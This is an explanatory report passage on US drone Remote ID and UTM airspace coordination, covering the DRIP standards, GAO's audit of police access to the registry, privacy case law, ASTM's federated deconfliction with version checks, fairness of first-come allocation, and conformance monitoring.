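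DRIP has so far succeeded much more as a standard than as a product. The working group published five documents over six years, and the IETF then closed it, noting in *Concluded WG Drone Remote ID Protocol (drip)* that it had completed everything in its charter. The implementations its participants mention are experimental. According to an early 2025 message on the IETF mailing list, Western Michigan University had test software for a drone and for a receiver on iPhones and Android phones, and Embry-Riddle was some way behind. Linköping University in Sweden has also built an experimental version.

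Stuart Card, one of DRIP's main designers, described three problems in his slides for a November 2025 meeting, *IETF124 updates (since interim) on externalities driving DRIP*. Only the working group itself had adopted DRIP's system for managing the registries' keys. Nobody had yet specified how to fill the registries with owners' private data and search them. The documents also lacked a single starting point that people in aviation could understand without knowing the IETF's work, which made it harder for regulators to accept DRIP and for manufacturers to build it.

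In April 2026, Robert Moskowitz, another of the designers, told the IETF list that he was working with the FAA on aircraft certificates that DRIP could use. This is encouraging, but no aviation authority appears to require DRIP. An American manufacturer can satisfy Part 89 without signing its drones' broadcasts, and has little reason to use battery life and radio capacity on signatures that hardly any phone can check.

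The FAA has been stricter about data that travels between companies. Its proposed BVLOS rule, as Card summarises it, would require service providers to prevent unauthorised access to their data and to prove where it came from. If the final rule keeps these provisions, a drone's flight plan will be better protected against forgery than the identity the drone broadcasts.

### From an identifier to an owner

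A genuine broadcast can lead police to a person in two ways. During the flight, an officer whose phone picks up the broadcast can walk to the operator's location or take-off point, whichever the drone reports, without using a registry. If the operator has left or is too far away, the officer needs the FAA's registry to match the drone's identifier to a name.

NASA had shown in 2018 that the registry search could be almost instant. *Remote ID for Rapid Assessment of Flight and Vehicle Information*, by Ishihara, Rios and Venkatesan, describes tests in New York and North Dakota. A handheld receiver picked up the drone's identifier and sent it to a service provider with special access for public safety. That provider queried a vehicle registry for the owner and the type of drone, and found the company that held the flight plan. It then compared the plan with the drone's reported position and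 returned the result to the officer.

Over 12 flights, the team made 326 look-ups and completed 306, or 94%. The average look-up took 1.2 seconds and the slowest took about 9.5. Receiving and decoding the signal added about 1.5 seconds on average.

The overall success rate overstates how well the technologies still in use performed. About 71% of the look-ups used ADS-B, which the FAA later ruled out for Remote ID, and none of these failed. Without them, the success rate falls to about four in five. Four of the 20 failures came from an infrared method that required the officer to aim a receiver at the moving drone. The other 16 occurred with a method based on public keys, but a database that had reached its connection limit probably caused them. They stopped once the team changed the settings.

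The tests were also small and orderly. Operators had registered their drones in advance, and the look-ups took place within 200 metres of the drone. Still, the tests show that the computing was easy. An officer with the right credentials could get an owner's contact details within seconds, six years before the FAA fully enforced Remote ID.

### What GAO found in 2024

In *Drones* (June 2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Remote ID in practice. It interviewed representatives of 23 law enforcement and drone groups, which it chose for their involvement in the subject, so they are not a representative sample. The tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. One local agency thought Remote ID could help with its work but did not know how to use it.

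Officers who picked up a drone's identifier had to send it to an agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program. In January 2024 the program had 25 agents for the whole country, and they also worked on drug and smuggling cases. FAA officials told GAO that the agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed the arrangement with GAO said it would significantly delay their response. One large city's police department had expected to be able to search the records itself once operators had to comply.

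Timing explains some of this. GAO did most of its work before full enforcement began, and the FAA had decided to focus on manufacturers first and consider police needs later. But the FAA had published the rule more than three years earlier, and the rule's main stated purpose was to let officials identify drones.

The delay was largely a matter of policy rather than technology. Until September 2023, the FAA's privacy notice for its registration records generally limited sharing with police to cases relevant to the agency's own enforcement. The FAA then expanded the notice to cover investigations of any potential violation of law and began developing an interface through which other agencies could search the registry. The Department of Homeland Security was to build the app that police would use.

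The FAA and Homeland Security were each waiting for the other. The FAA had not started testing its interface because there was no app to connect to it. Homeland Security had not given the FAA a list of requirements and had no planning documents for the app. As a stopgap, the FAA was giving about 6,000 of its safety inspectors and technicians access to the registry, but it had not told the police, and the arrangement would not provide answers in real time.

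### Progress since the audit

GAO made four recommendations, and its page on the audit recorded two as complete by mid-2026:

| Recommendation | Status | Latest development |
|---|---|---|
| FAA to help police use Remote ID | Closed | FAA demonstrated a look-up app at a conference in March 2026 |
| FAA to plan its registry interface | Closed | FAA documented the finished interface in January 2026 |
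| Homeland Security to plan its app | Open | Target date of 31 August 2025 passed; GAO was awaiting a reply |
| FAA to find a way to provide networked drone data | Open | FAA said in May 2026 that its BVLOS rule would address this |

The interface, DiSCVR (Drone Information Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting), lets authorised users retrieve a drone's registration, compliance record and flight authorisations. Agencies within Homeland Security can use it under an agreement with the FAA. The Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access to the FAA's drone records. The FBI, which local police may call about a suspicious drone, is part of the Justice Department and so isn't covered by the agreement.

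There is little evidence that police training has improved. GAO closed its recommendation on training after seeing presentation materials from one conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, where FAA staff briefed officers and showed them an app that displays registration data for nearby drones. The materials show that the app exists, but not how many of the country's police forces have it or know about it.

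The recommendation on networked data stems from the FAA's decision to require only broadcast and leave internet-based identification to companies. A commercial drone group told GAO that companies were generally unwilling to build internet-based identification in addition to the required broadcast, partly because of signal interference. The FAA is now relying on the pending BVLOS rule.

### How much the public should see

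Police want faster access to owners' records, while many operators think their drones already reveal too much. The FAA calls Remote ID a "digital license plate", but it also shows people nearby where the operator is, which a licence plate does not. During the rulemaking, operators objected that broadcasting their location could expose them to harassment or theft.

Card and colleagues describe a more limited aim for a security system, which is to let members of the public record an identifier that means nothing to them and report it to the authorities, who alone can look up the operator. The FAA follows this model for names, which it generally does not release, but not for locations. The registration number that European drones broadcast leaves out three characters, which authorities use to verify the number in the registration database.

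A permanent serial number lets an observer link one flight to the next, even without the operator's name. A competitor with a few receivers could learn a delivery company's routes, and a neighbour could work out when a particular hobbyist tends to fly. A session identifier would prevent this by giving the drone a new number for each flight, while the authorities kept a record of which drone had used it. Part 89 allows session identifiers, but in 2024 GAO described them as an option operators might have in the future.

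*Registration & Usage of DRIP Entity Tags for Trustworthy Air Domain Awareness* (Wiethuechter and Moskowitz, 2025) proposes using DRIP identifiers as session identifiers. A drone would register a new key before a flight, and the public would see an unfamiliar but verifiable number. The registry could still trace that number to the owner, so better privacy need not reduce accountability. However, a new identifier would not hide the operator's location, so someone who always flies from the same garden would still be easy to recognise.

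### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, who owned a racing-drone shop, challenged the FAA's rule in court. He argued that making drones broadcast their operators' locations amounted to a warrantless search, in breach of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected his constitutional challenge and his objections to how the FAA had made the rule.

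Government monitoring generally counts as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court reasoned that people nearly always fly drones in the open air and in public view, so they generally cannot expect the location of the drone or its operator to stay private during a flight.

Brennan relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a mobile phone company. The appeals court found Remote ID quite different because it operates only while a drone is flying, whereas people carry phones almost everywhere and the records can reveal most of their lives.

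Brennan had also challenged the rule as a whole, so it was not enough for him to describe situations in which it might be unconstitutional, such as flying from a private back garden. The court left room for later challenges if the government used the data more intrusively, for instance to build a long-term record of someone's movements.

The court's reasoning is more convincing for the drone than for its operator. Anyone on the street can see a drone, but the operator may be out of sight behind a building, and the FAA required the broadcast because operators are hard to find. The ruling also leaves private tracking unsettled, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and doesn't protect operators from a neighbour or a rival company that records their broadcasts.

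### Drones that send nothing

Remote ID is a cooperative system, so it works only if the drone takes part. Signatures can expose a false message, and a faster registry can identify the owner from a true one, but neither helps against a malicious operator whose drone transmits nothing.

Ishihara and colleagues considered drones that don't broadcast in their designs for NASA. If such a drone appears where an operator has filed a flight plan, the system can suggest that operator as the likely match. If there is no flight plan, the system can only report that the drone isn't taking part in UTM. In both cases, some other sensor has to find the drone first.

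Authorities therefore also buy equipment that detects drones independently, including radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers. Until recently, police in the United States were unsure whether some of this equipment broke laws against intercepting communications. In late November 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion concluding that, with a few exceptions, radar, acoustic, optical, infrared and radio-frequency detection do not violate wiretapping and related surveillance laws (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*).

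The opinion doesn't cover stopping a drone. Police forces need accreditation, written policies, money and a place at the FBI's training centre to do that, and demand for the training exceeds capacity. Charles Werner, who directs the public safety group DroneResponders, told Wilkinson that detection would at least give local forces data on bad actors and the volume of traffic. He said they had struggled to make a case for funding without such data.

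Unlike Remote ID, independent detection such as radar can reveal a drone whose operator wants to hide. But radar can't identify the owner, and it may be unable to distinguish a smuggler's drone from a television crew's, so security staff need both. Card and colleagues point out that security staff can benefit from signed identities even if few other operators adopt them, because they can equip their own drones and those of partners they trust. If radar shows five drones at a stadium and three send valid signatures from the police and the broadcaster, officers can concentrate on the other two.

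## How do competing service providers share one airspace?

In the UTM design that American companies now use, each service provider keeps its own customers' flight plans, and no central computer holds them all. A shared index, the discovery service, shows only which providers have plans in an area. To add a flight, a provider gets the nearby plans from the providers that hold them, plans the new flight to avoid them, and proves to the index that it has the latest versions.

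ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021) sets the rules for this exchange. The industry usually calls it F3548-21. ASTM wrote it for use in any country and left each regulator to decide which parts to require. The American network runs its discovery service on free software from InterUSS, an open-source Linux Foundation project.

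ASTM calculates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. This estimate depends on assumptions, mainly about how many drones take part and how often they stray from their plans. ASTM's standard doesn't protect against drones that don't take part, and it covers crewed aircraft only where someone has marked off airspace for them in advance.

### What the discovery service stores

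For each plan, the discovery service stores an identifier, the responsible provider and its contact details, the start and end times, the plan's status and a version number. It doesn't store the route. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* presents this as a way to protect the privacy of operators and their customers.

The index does need a rough location. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) describes the airspace as a grid of cells on a flat map. Each cell lists the flights in it and how to reach their providers. A provider can register one large volume that encloses its whole flight instead of the exact blocks, so a search finds every plan that overlaps, plus some that are only close. A nearby plan requires an extra look-up by the searching provider, but a missed overlap could cause a collision.

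If only one machine held the index, its failure would stop everyone. Several organisations can each run a synchronised copy, so a provider can switch to another if its usual one fails. Rios says the companies also had a commercial motive for hosting the index together, because they wanted to avoid anyone having to "pick a winner" to run it.

The copies must behave as a single index. Rios says that coordinating two separate indexes is like prisoners playing chess from different cells, calling out their moves and each keeping track on their own board. This can work, but it is easy to make mistakes.

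### The case for a single provider

A regulator could avoid much of this coordination between providers by appointing one company to hold every flight plan, because that company would have no competitors' software to connect to.

A single system should be cheaper to build and test, but there is little evidence on what each design costs to run. In *One year on*, a review of the American network published by Unmanned Airspace, Butterworth-Hayes compares the network with Europe's more centralised architecture and finds the economics hard to judge. Some American providers are delivery companies that plan their own flights, others sell planning to many operators, and public bodies have separate funding.

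ASTM's one argument about efficiency is that when providers exchange blocks of airspace, only the provider that plans a flight needs to know how that drone performs. If they exchanged simple routes, each would need an accurate model of everyone else's drones, or would have to apply the same cautious margins to all of them. This is a good reason to exchange blocks, but not to prefer several providers, because a central company could accept blocks too.

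The federated design has a mixed effect on privacy. No single provider has to see every company's routes, as a central provider would. But when two flights come close, each provider gets the other's exact blocks and times. A provider can also subscribe to updates for an area where it has no flights yet. Several providers are delivery companies, so rivals can learn a good deal about one another's routes. A central provider could hide those routes from rivals by telling each company only that a time was unavailable.

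The argument from competition is stronger. With several providers, an operator can leave one that charges too much, or become its own provider. Amit Ganjoo, whose company ANRA Technologies sells these services, told Butterworth-Hayes that he expected providers to specialise in particular uses. He has an interest in that outcome, but a sole provider would have little reason to serve unusual customers well.

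The federated design should be at its best when a provider fails, because if a single central provider went down, nobody could register a flight. Under the ASTM standard, a provider's failure should stop only its own customers from starting new flights, without making anyone less safe. But Butterworth-Hayes reports that when certain companies' systems failed during qualification, other companies could not get new flights authorised either. Industry sources told him that these incidents were very rare and that companies dealt with them quickly. A likely cause is that a provider can't register a flight near another company's plan until it has obtained that plan, and a failed server can't supply it.

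### Registering a flight

Suppose an operator asks its provider, B, to arrange a delivery. B first turns the route into an operational intent, which is made up of one or more blocks of airspace. Each block has a floor, a ceiling, an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. A flight that surveys a field might need just one large block. The blocks have to allow for errors in the mapped route, steering and navigation, and the times for wind and late departures. A drone that flies more precisely can use narrower blocks, which leaves more room for others.

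B also needs access tokens, which are short signed files that show who B is and what it may do. An authority trusted by all the providers issues them. A token lasts an hour at most and should cover only one kind of task, such as coordinating plans. It normally names the one server that may accept it, so a company that receives B's token can't use it to impersonate B elsewhere.

B then sends the discovery service the area and time of the flight. The reply lists the plans there and the provider responsible for each. B contacts those providers directly, and each sends back the exact blocks, the flight's priority and the plan's version number. The version number is a string of at least 16 characters that changes whenever the plan does.

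Now B can look for conflicts. ASTM defines two plans as conflicting if a block from one shares any point with a block from the other and the flights have reserved those blocks for overlapping periods. B doesn't add a safety distance, because the blocks already include margins. If B finds a conflict, it can change the route, the height or the time. ASTM doesn't prescribe how, so that providers can compete on finding good routes.

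To register the plan, B sends the discovery service the flight's approximate extent, the address of B's server and the version numbers of all nearby plans. If the version numbers are complete and current, the service adds the flight to the index and replies with a list of providers subscribed to updates for that area. B then sends the full plan directly to those providers. B must also keep a subscription for the space and time of its flight, so that it hears about later changes. The discovery service will not let B cancel that subscription while the flight depends on it.

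When the operator is ready to fly, it activates the plan, and B has to supply current version numbers again. After the flight, B deletes the plan.

The same index lists what ASTM calls constraints, such as a temporary closure around a fire. Only organisations authorised by the regulator can create them. The provider tells the operator about a constraint, but the operator is responsible for obeying it.

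### When a plan changes before another is registered

Suppose provider A already has a drone crossing a river one morning, and provider B wants to send one across at the same place and height. B's plan could be out of date by the time B tries to register it.

1. B finds A's flight in the index and gets the plan from A. A's drone has the block over the river from 10:05 to 10:08. Call this version 1.
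2. B prepares a crossing from 10:09 to 10:12, which doesn't overlap with A's.
3. Before B registers, A's operator learns that a parcel is late. A moves its crossing to 10:08–10:11. B's flight isn't in the index yet, so A finds no conflict. The discovery service accepts the change and issues version 2.
4. B tries to register its flight and cites version 1. The discovery service rejects the request because A's plan is now at version 2. The rejection lists A's flight as one that B has to look at again.
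5. B gets the new plan from A and sees that the two crossings would overlap from 10:09 to 10:11. It moves its own to 10:12–10:15.
6. B tries again and cites version 2. The discovery service accepts the plan, and B sends a copy to A.

If B had registered before A made its change, A's request would have lacked the version number of B's new plan. The service would therefore have rejected the request, and A would have had to plan around B.

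The standard's published interface describes the list of version numbers as proof that a provider "was aware of the current state of the airspace". InterUSS runs automated tests of this requirement. In one test, described in a published report on the American network, InterUSS left out the required version number when it tried to register a plan that overlapped with an existing one. The discovery service correctly rejected the new plan and listed the conflicting one.

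Database engineers call this method optimistic concurrency control, a name InterUSS used in its early documentation. It is "optimistic" because each provider plans without reserving the airspace, assuming that nothing will change. The system checks that assumption at the end. Locking the area until B has finished would hold up every other provider, and if B's software crashed, someone would have to release the lock.

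The drawback is that a provider may have to start again several times in busy airspace. Each time, at least one other provider gets its plan accepted, so the network as a whole still makes progress. But a provider with slow software could be forced to restart repeatedly while faster ones get their plans accepted.

The check also depends on all copies of the index matching. If two providers registered overlapping flights through different copies before those copies synced, both requests could succeed. Rios therefore lists consistency first among the qualities this service needs, and notes that designers of distributed databases have to trade it off against availability and speed. When the copies lose contact with each other, refusing new flights is safer than accepting ones that might conflict.

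The discovery service can't check whether B's plan avoids A's, because it has neither route. It checks only that B has the latest version number. If faulty software at B registered an overlapping flight with the correct number, the service would accept it. A would probably notice the overlap when B's plan arrived, but only after B had registered it. The version check prevents honest providers from acting on old information, but the network needs other ways to make sure its members' software works.

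### Priority flights and equal flights

ASTM leaves regulators to decide which flights have priority. A lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one. The regulator can allow or forbid overlaps between flights of equal priority. A country might let hobbyists share a block of airspace and keep their drones apart by eye, in which case the providers only have to warn both sides. If the regulator forbids overlaps, the flight planned first keeps the block and the later one must find another route or time.

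NASA had wanted a fuller set of rules. Rios (2018), in *UAS Traffic Management (UTM) Project Strategic Deconfliction*, proposed that any two providers with the same data should independently reach the same answer about which flight has priority, so that they would not need a referee. NASA also wanted providers to be able to negotiate, as long as every negotiation was certain to end. Some of the companies and specialists it surveyed worried that operators would exaggerate their priority and crowd out ordinary flights.

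The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* lists priority for public safety drones among the five core principles of UTM, but the American network seems to have started without priority levels. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, describes a new version of the network's rules that adds two levels, high and low. DroneUp had to pass tests on the new version by 6 March 2026.

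Under those rules, an operator that wants high priority has to justify it to a network committee. A high-priority flight may then overlap with low-priority ones, even those already in the air. If the low-priority drone is still on the ground, its provider can't activate the plan until the conflict is gone. If it is flying, the provider warns the operator, and the pilot decides what to do.

The committee is a sensible safeguard against the abuse that NASA's respondents feared, but it suits an organisation that regularly needs priority, such as a police force, better than an operator facing a sudden emergency.

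### Agreements and entry tests

The discovery service can't detect a careless or dishonest provider, so the companies also rely on contracts and tests. The Global UTM Association (GUTMA), an industry body, wrote a template for agreements between competing providers. Seven drone operators, including Wing, Zipline and Amazon's Prime Air, adapted it for the Dallas area with ANRA as a service provider, according to Unmanned Airspace. A drone research centre at Virginia Tech coordinated the early work.

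The companies published their agreement in May 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *Virginia Tech helps operationalise first UTM in the United States* describes it as a guide to participating, settling disputes and admitting new members. Any public or private organisation that provides UTM services may apply to join.

The FAA asks a new provider in this network for four main items:

- **A signed joinder agreement**, which commits it to the network's existing rules.
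- **A service description**, which sets out what the service does.
- **A traceability matrix**, which matches each requirement to evidence that the provider meets it.
- **A passing test report from InterUSS**, without which the application can't go any further.

The test report matters most, because it covers how the provider's software behaves. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires the report to come from a test harness the agency accepts. A test harness is a program that sends the software requests, including some it should reject, and checks the replies against the standard. The FAA doesn't expect applicants to submit the detailed results, so it relies heavily on the quality of the tests. It reviews the service to judge how far it reduces risk, so that operators can rely on it when they apply for waivers, but stresses that this review is not a certification.

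In *It works! Lessons from GUTMA's Harmonized Skies 2024*, Babiarz, Boekholt and colleagues describe automated tests as "gates" that new providers pass through to join, and argue that the tests improve the quality of the data providers exchange. All four authors help run GUTMA or promote InterUSS, so they are not neutral, but their argument is sound. Ten companies would need 45 sets of tests if every pair had to test its connection separately, but only ten sets with a common harness.

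Newcomers have 60 days to complete the joining process, plus an automatic 30-day extension, but Butterworth-Hayes found that some could not finish even with the extra time. The network was considering a longer period. Members have also had to change the rules regularly, partly because companies from outside aviation interpreted the design differently, and each change takes 90 days.

The members also commit to minimum levels of service, because each company's flights depend on the others' servers. Sebastian Babiarz, who worked for DroneUp and was co-president of GUTMA, said at a 2024 conference that "we will all depend on each other". Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World* reports that these commitments cover service performance but leave each company to decide how far apart to keep its drones. ASTM also allows an authorised arbiter to mark a provider as down in the discovery service if it stops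 responding properly. The discovery service then blocks that provider from making certain changes.

According to Lamprecht, the new version also requires providers to delete flight plans received from other companies within 45 days, unless a regulator needs them for longer, for instance to investigate an incident. This prevents a company from building a permanent archive of a rival's flights, but 45 days is long enough to learn the rival's regular routes.

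### Is first come, first served fair?

The strongest complaint about this system is that whoever files first holds the airspace. Filing early costs nothing under the ASTM standard, so a large company with predictable routes could claim the best times, and bigger blocks than it needs, long before a smaller one knows what its customers want. ASTM acknowledges that the 2021 standard has no requirements for fairness or equitable access. The standard only requires providers to keep records that could inform such rules later.

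Allocating airspace only by order of filing also favours some types of business over others. *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by the non-profit research organisation CNA, assumed in its simulations that operators would file half of all parcel deliveries at least an hour ahead. They would file food deliveries only 15 or 30 minutes ahead, because they can't plan a flight before the customer orders. Parcel deliveries would therefore often get airspace ahead of food deliveries. Emergency flights, which the study assumed would have 15 minutes' notice, would do worst of all without a priority rule.

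Defenders of the current system can reply that the problem is still small. Babiarz and colleagues note that the first flights in Texas lasted only a few minutes, so each one blocks little airspace. CNA reports that operators in the Dallas area were still resolving conflicts manually, case by case. ASTM also intends providers to make their blocks no larger or longer than safety requires. Short flights and manual resolution will help less as traffic grows, and someone has to check that providers keep their blocks as small as ASTM intends.

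CNA tested a lottery as an alternative. Operators file their requests as usual, but shortly before each hour a program randomly orders all the flights due to leave in that hour and schedules them one by one. Filing early then gives no advantage over others in the same hour. Flights with higher priority still go first.

In July 2025, CNA and its partners tried both methods at a test range near Fairbanks, Alaska. Each trial had the same 20 planned flights, five of them simulated. The team also tested whether it helped to divide a long flight into three segments (the trip out, the task and the trip back), so that the operator didn't hold the whole route for the whole flight. The results below come from trials with priority levels and temporary airspace closures:

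| | Average departure delay | Average wait for a final departure time |
|---|---|---|
| First filed, whole flights | 24.0 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| Lottery, whole flights | 15.0 minutes | 36.4 minutes |
| First filed, segmented flights | 13.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Lottery, segmented flights | 13.8 minutes | 38.8 minutes |

The lottery cut delays for whole flights, although much of the difference came from a single flight that left 130 minutes late under the first-filed rule. Without that flight, the average delay under that rule would have been about 18 minutes. When the team divided the flights into segments, the lottery had no advantage. Operators also waited far longer to learn when they could leave.

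CNA ran each trial only once, moved one indoors because of rain, and did not let drones avoid each other by flying at different heights, as they could in practice. The results therefore only suggest that smaller reservations may reduce delay as much as a different queue would. CNA's larger set of simulations also favoured both the lottery and segmented flights, but CNA cautioned that their effects in other settings still needed study.

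An hourly lottery would stop parcel companies from claiming airspace early, but it would work badly for some businesses, such as food delivery. Under CNA's rules, a flight filed in the same hour as its planned departure moves automatically to the next hour. With 15 or 30 minutes' notice, this would happen to about five in eight food deliveries.

To run a lottery, competing providers would also have to appoint an organiser or agree on a random draw that nobody could rig. In CNA's trials, one program collected all the requests and drew the order, but UTM's designers had avoided that kind of central planner. First come, first served needs no organiser or draw, because the version check already enforces it.

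ASTM is now revising the standard, and its *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the main topics. Negotiation would let a company that filed early give up a block of airspace to another company that needs it more, but the first company would need a reason to do so, such as payment or the expectation of a favour in return.

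## What happens when a drone leaves its plan?

Strategic deconfliction protects drones only while they keep to their plans, and conformance monitoring checks whether they do. A drone conforms while it is inside the blocks of airspace in its active plan, at the times its operator reserved.

ASTM describes two kinds of monitoring. Live monitoring compares a drone's position with its blocks during the flight and warns nearby providers if the drone leaves them. Aggregate monitoring checks whether an operator's drones stayed inside their blocks often enough across recent flights for strategic deconfliction to work. Every provider that coordinates flight plans under the standard must do aggregate monitoring, while live monitoring is a separate, optional role.

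### The states of a flight

At any moment a plan is in one of five states, which determine what its provider has to share:

| State | What puts a flight in it | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The provider has found no forbidden conflict and registered the plan | Shares the plan with nearby providers |
| Activated | The operator announces the start, or the drone moves | Compares the drone's position with its blocks |
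| Nonconforming | The drone leaves its blocks, starts at the wrong time or place, or stops reporting its position | Adds blocks where the drone may go and warns nearby providers |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | Replaces all the blocks and warns nearby providers again |
| Ended | The operator has finished with the airspace | Deletes the plan |

A flight can be nonconforming before takeoff if the operator tries to start too early. A flight also becomes nonconforming when its position reports have been missing for a set time, because without them the provider can't tell whether the drone is in its block.

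When a drone leaves its plan, its provider must publish where the drone may go, even if that area overlaps someone else's block of airspace. The provider must warn others within five seconds, according to the FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023).

### A drone that returns and one that does not

Suppose provider A's drone has a block over a river from 10:05 to 10:08. Provider B's drone will cross a little way downstream at 10:07, and the two plans don't conflict.

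1. At 10:06 a gust pushes A's drone out of the side of its block. A's software sees this in the position reports and changes the flight's state to nonconforming.
2. A adds a temporary block that covers the drone and its expected route back. This block overlaps B's.
3. A sends the new details to B, which can now ask for the drone's live position. B's operator decides whether to wait, go around or carry on.
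4. Half a minute later the drone is back inside its original block. A removes the temporary block, returns the flight to the activated state and tells B, whose software finds that the conflict has gone.

If instead a motor is failing and the drone can't fly back against the wind, the first three steps are the same, but then the operator or its software declares the flight contingent. If neither does, A's software makes the change automatically once the drone has been nonconforming for a set time.

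A then withdraws the original blocks along with the temporary one, and publishes new blocks for where the drone is likely to go. These can be narrow if the drone is following a known route to an emergency landing site. If the operator has lost control, A may only be able to mark out the drone's remaining range. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and has ten minutes of battery left could, in still air, reach anywhere within 9 kilometres, an area of about 250 square kilometres.

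A contingent flight can't return to the activated state, even if the drone recovers. It can only end.

The network never steers either drone. Other providers must plan new flights around all of A's blocks, including the added ones, but an operator whose plan already overlaps them takes whatever action it thinks necessary. ASTM takes no position on whether the warnings are useful for last-minute avoidance. They probably come too late for much of it. In five seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres, and two drones approaching head-on at that speed close a gap of 150 metres. B's operator also needs time to notice the alert and respond.

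### Who does the watching

Each provider monitors its own customers' drones, normally using position data the drones send. The regulator can also approve an operator's own way of detecting problems. This is sometimes the only practical choice, for example when a drone is inspecting the inside of an electricity pylon and the structure blocks its radio link. A person watching the drone can then report whether it is where it should be. An operator may also have approval to rely on onboard equipment that corrects the drone's course, and to tell the provider only when that equipment fails.

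Providers have a conflict of interest because their income depends on the operators they have to report, and a strict provider could lose customers to a lenient one. Some American delivery companies act as their own providers, so they report on themselves. Each report reveals a problem to rivals and may disrupt their flights.

An operator's conflict of interest over reporting a deviation is probably weakest when the deviation is most dangerous. If its drone is drifting across a city, the operator wants others to keep clear, because a collision would destroy its drone too. It has less reason to report a drone that slips a few metres outside its block of airspace on every trip.

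Competing providers would struggle to catch this because they may request a drone's live position only while its own provider lists the flight as nonconforming or contingent. If provider A's software wrongly lists the flight as activated, provider B has no right to the data that would reveal the mistake. The restriction protects commercial privacy, but it also prevents others from checking a problem until the drone's provider reports it.

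The FAA, as the regulator, has more power. Its *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), a checklist for reviewing service providers, asks them to keep their service data for at least 45 days and hand it over within three business days of a request. The FAA also wants a way to monitor or test each service itself. Investigators could therefore replay a flight and check whether the provider should have sent a warning, but only if someone has a reason to request the data.

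Automated tests are a weaker check on honesty, because they can show that software detects a stray drone when it receives accurate positions, but not that an operator will send them.

Remote ID provides a partly separate source of position data. An official with a receiver could compare a drone's broadcast position with its flight plan, as Ishihara and colleagues did in NASA's 2018 tests. However, the broadcast also comes from the drone, usually without a signature, and receivers cover little of the country. ResilienX's *Security and Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems*, a vendor's report on an FAA-backed project, argues for a service that monitors the performance of the whole network. Such a service would need data that the companies don't currently share.

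### How large to make a reserved block

ASTM's numerical target is that a drone must be inside its activated plan for at least 95% of total flight time (quoted in Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024, *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*). On a 30-minute flight, that allows 90 seconds outside the plan, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 1.35 kilometres.

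The easiest way to meet the target is to reserve more airspace. Egorov, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation*, estimated how much more, in work by Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They simulated drones with random errors in heading and speed, and calculated the margin each would need on either side of its route:

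| Typical error in heading and speed | Margin for 90% conformance | Margin for 95% | Margin for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees, 5 metres a second | 43 m | 48 m | 82 m |
| 10 degrees, 10 metres a second | 54 m | 80 m | 122 m |
| 15 degrees, 15 metres a second | 92 m | 146 m | 274 m |

The middle drone needs a corridor 160 metres wide to reach 95% conformance and about 240 metres wide to reach 99%. To gain those four percentage points, the operator has to keep others out of about 50% more airspace.

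A very tight corridor could disrupt more traffic than a slightly wider one, because the drone would leave it more often. With a margin of 54 metres, the same drone would spend a tenth of its flight outside its corridor, twice what the standard allows. Each exit triggers warnings and adds temporary blocks that others must plan around.

ASTM wants blocks kept small, but operators have an incentive to reserve large ones. An operator with a large block gets fewer violations, while its competitors face longer routes and delays. The FAA asks providers to explain how they chose their margins and to show how reliably drones will stay inside them. That evidence should expose blocks that are too small, but it is less likely to expose ones that are too large, since drones will stay inside those very reliably.

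In a 2024 study for NASA, Xue and colleagues also argue that the 95% target is not enough alone, because it does not specify how far a drone may stray during the other 5% of the flight. The standard allows two blocks to sit side by side with almost no gap, so drones only just outside their blocks could meet.

To estimate the danger, the NASA team assumed that a drone's position follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculated the collision risk for sample pairs of blocks reserved for the same 60 seconds. A 100-foot gap between two parallel blocks next to each other cut the risk by a factor of about 3,700, but a 500-foot gap between two blocks set at an angle cut it by a factor of only about four. The team therefore proposed requiring providers to keep plans far enough apart to meet a safety target, instead of only preventing overlaps.

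The exact figures depend heavily on the assumed bell curve, because collisions happen in its tails, where a small error in the shape matters a great deal. Xue and colleagues propose that operators collect position data to test the assumption. The basic objection holds even if the assumption is wrong, because any drone that spends time outside its block can meet a neighbour there.

### How much conformance and participation matter

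The 2021 simulations also tested how much safety strategic deconfliction adds. In each run, nine drones flew at the same height over an area three kilometres square, each to a random destination and back. A program delayed departures until none of the blocks overlapped. Egorov and colleagues measured how often drones came too close to each other and compared this with runs without deconfliction. They simulated about 18 million flight hours in all.

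The next table gives the risk that remained, as a share of the risk without deconfliction, when each block had a time margin of five seconds:

| Margin around the route | At least 90% conformance | At least 95% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.4% | 1.8% | Not achieved |
| 100 m | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 300 m | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 600 m | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

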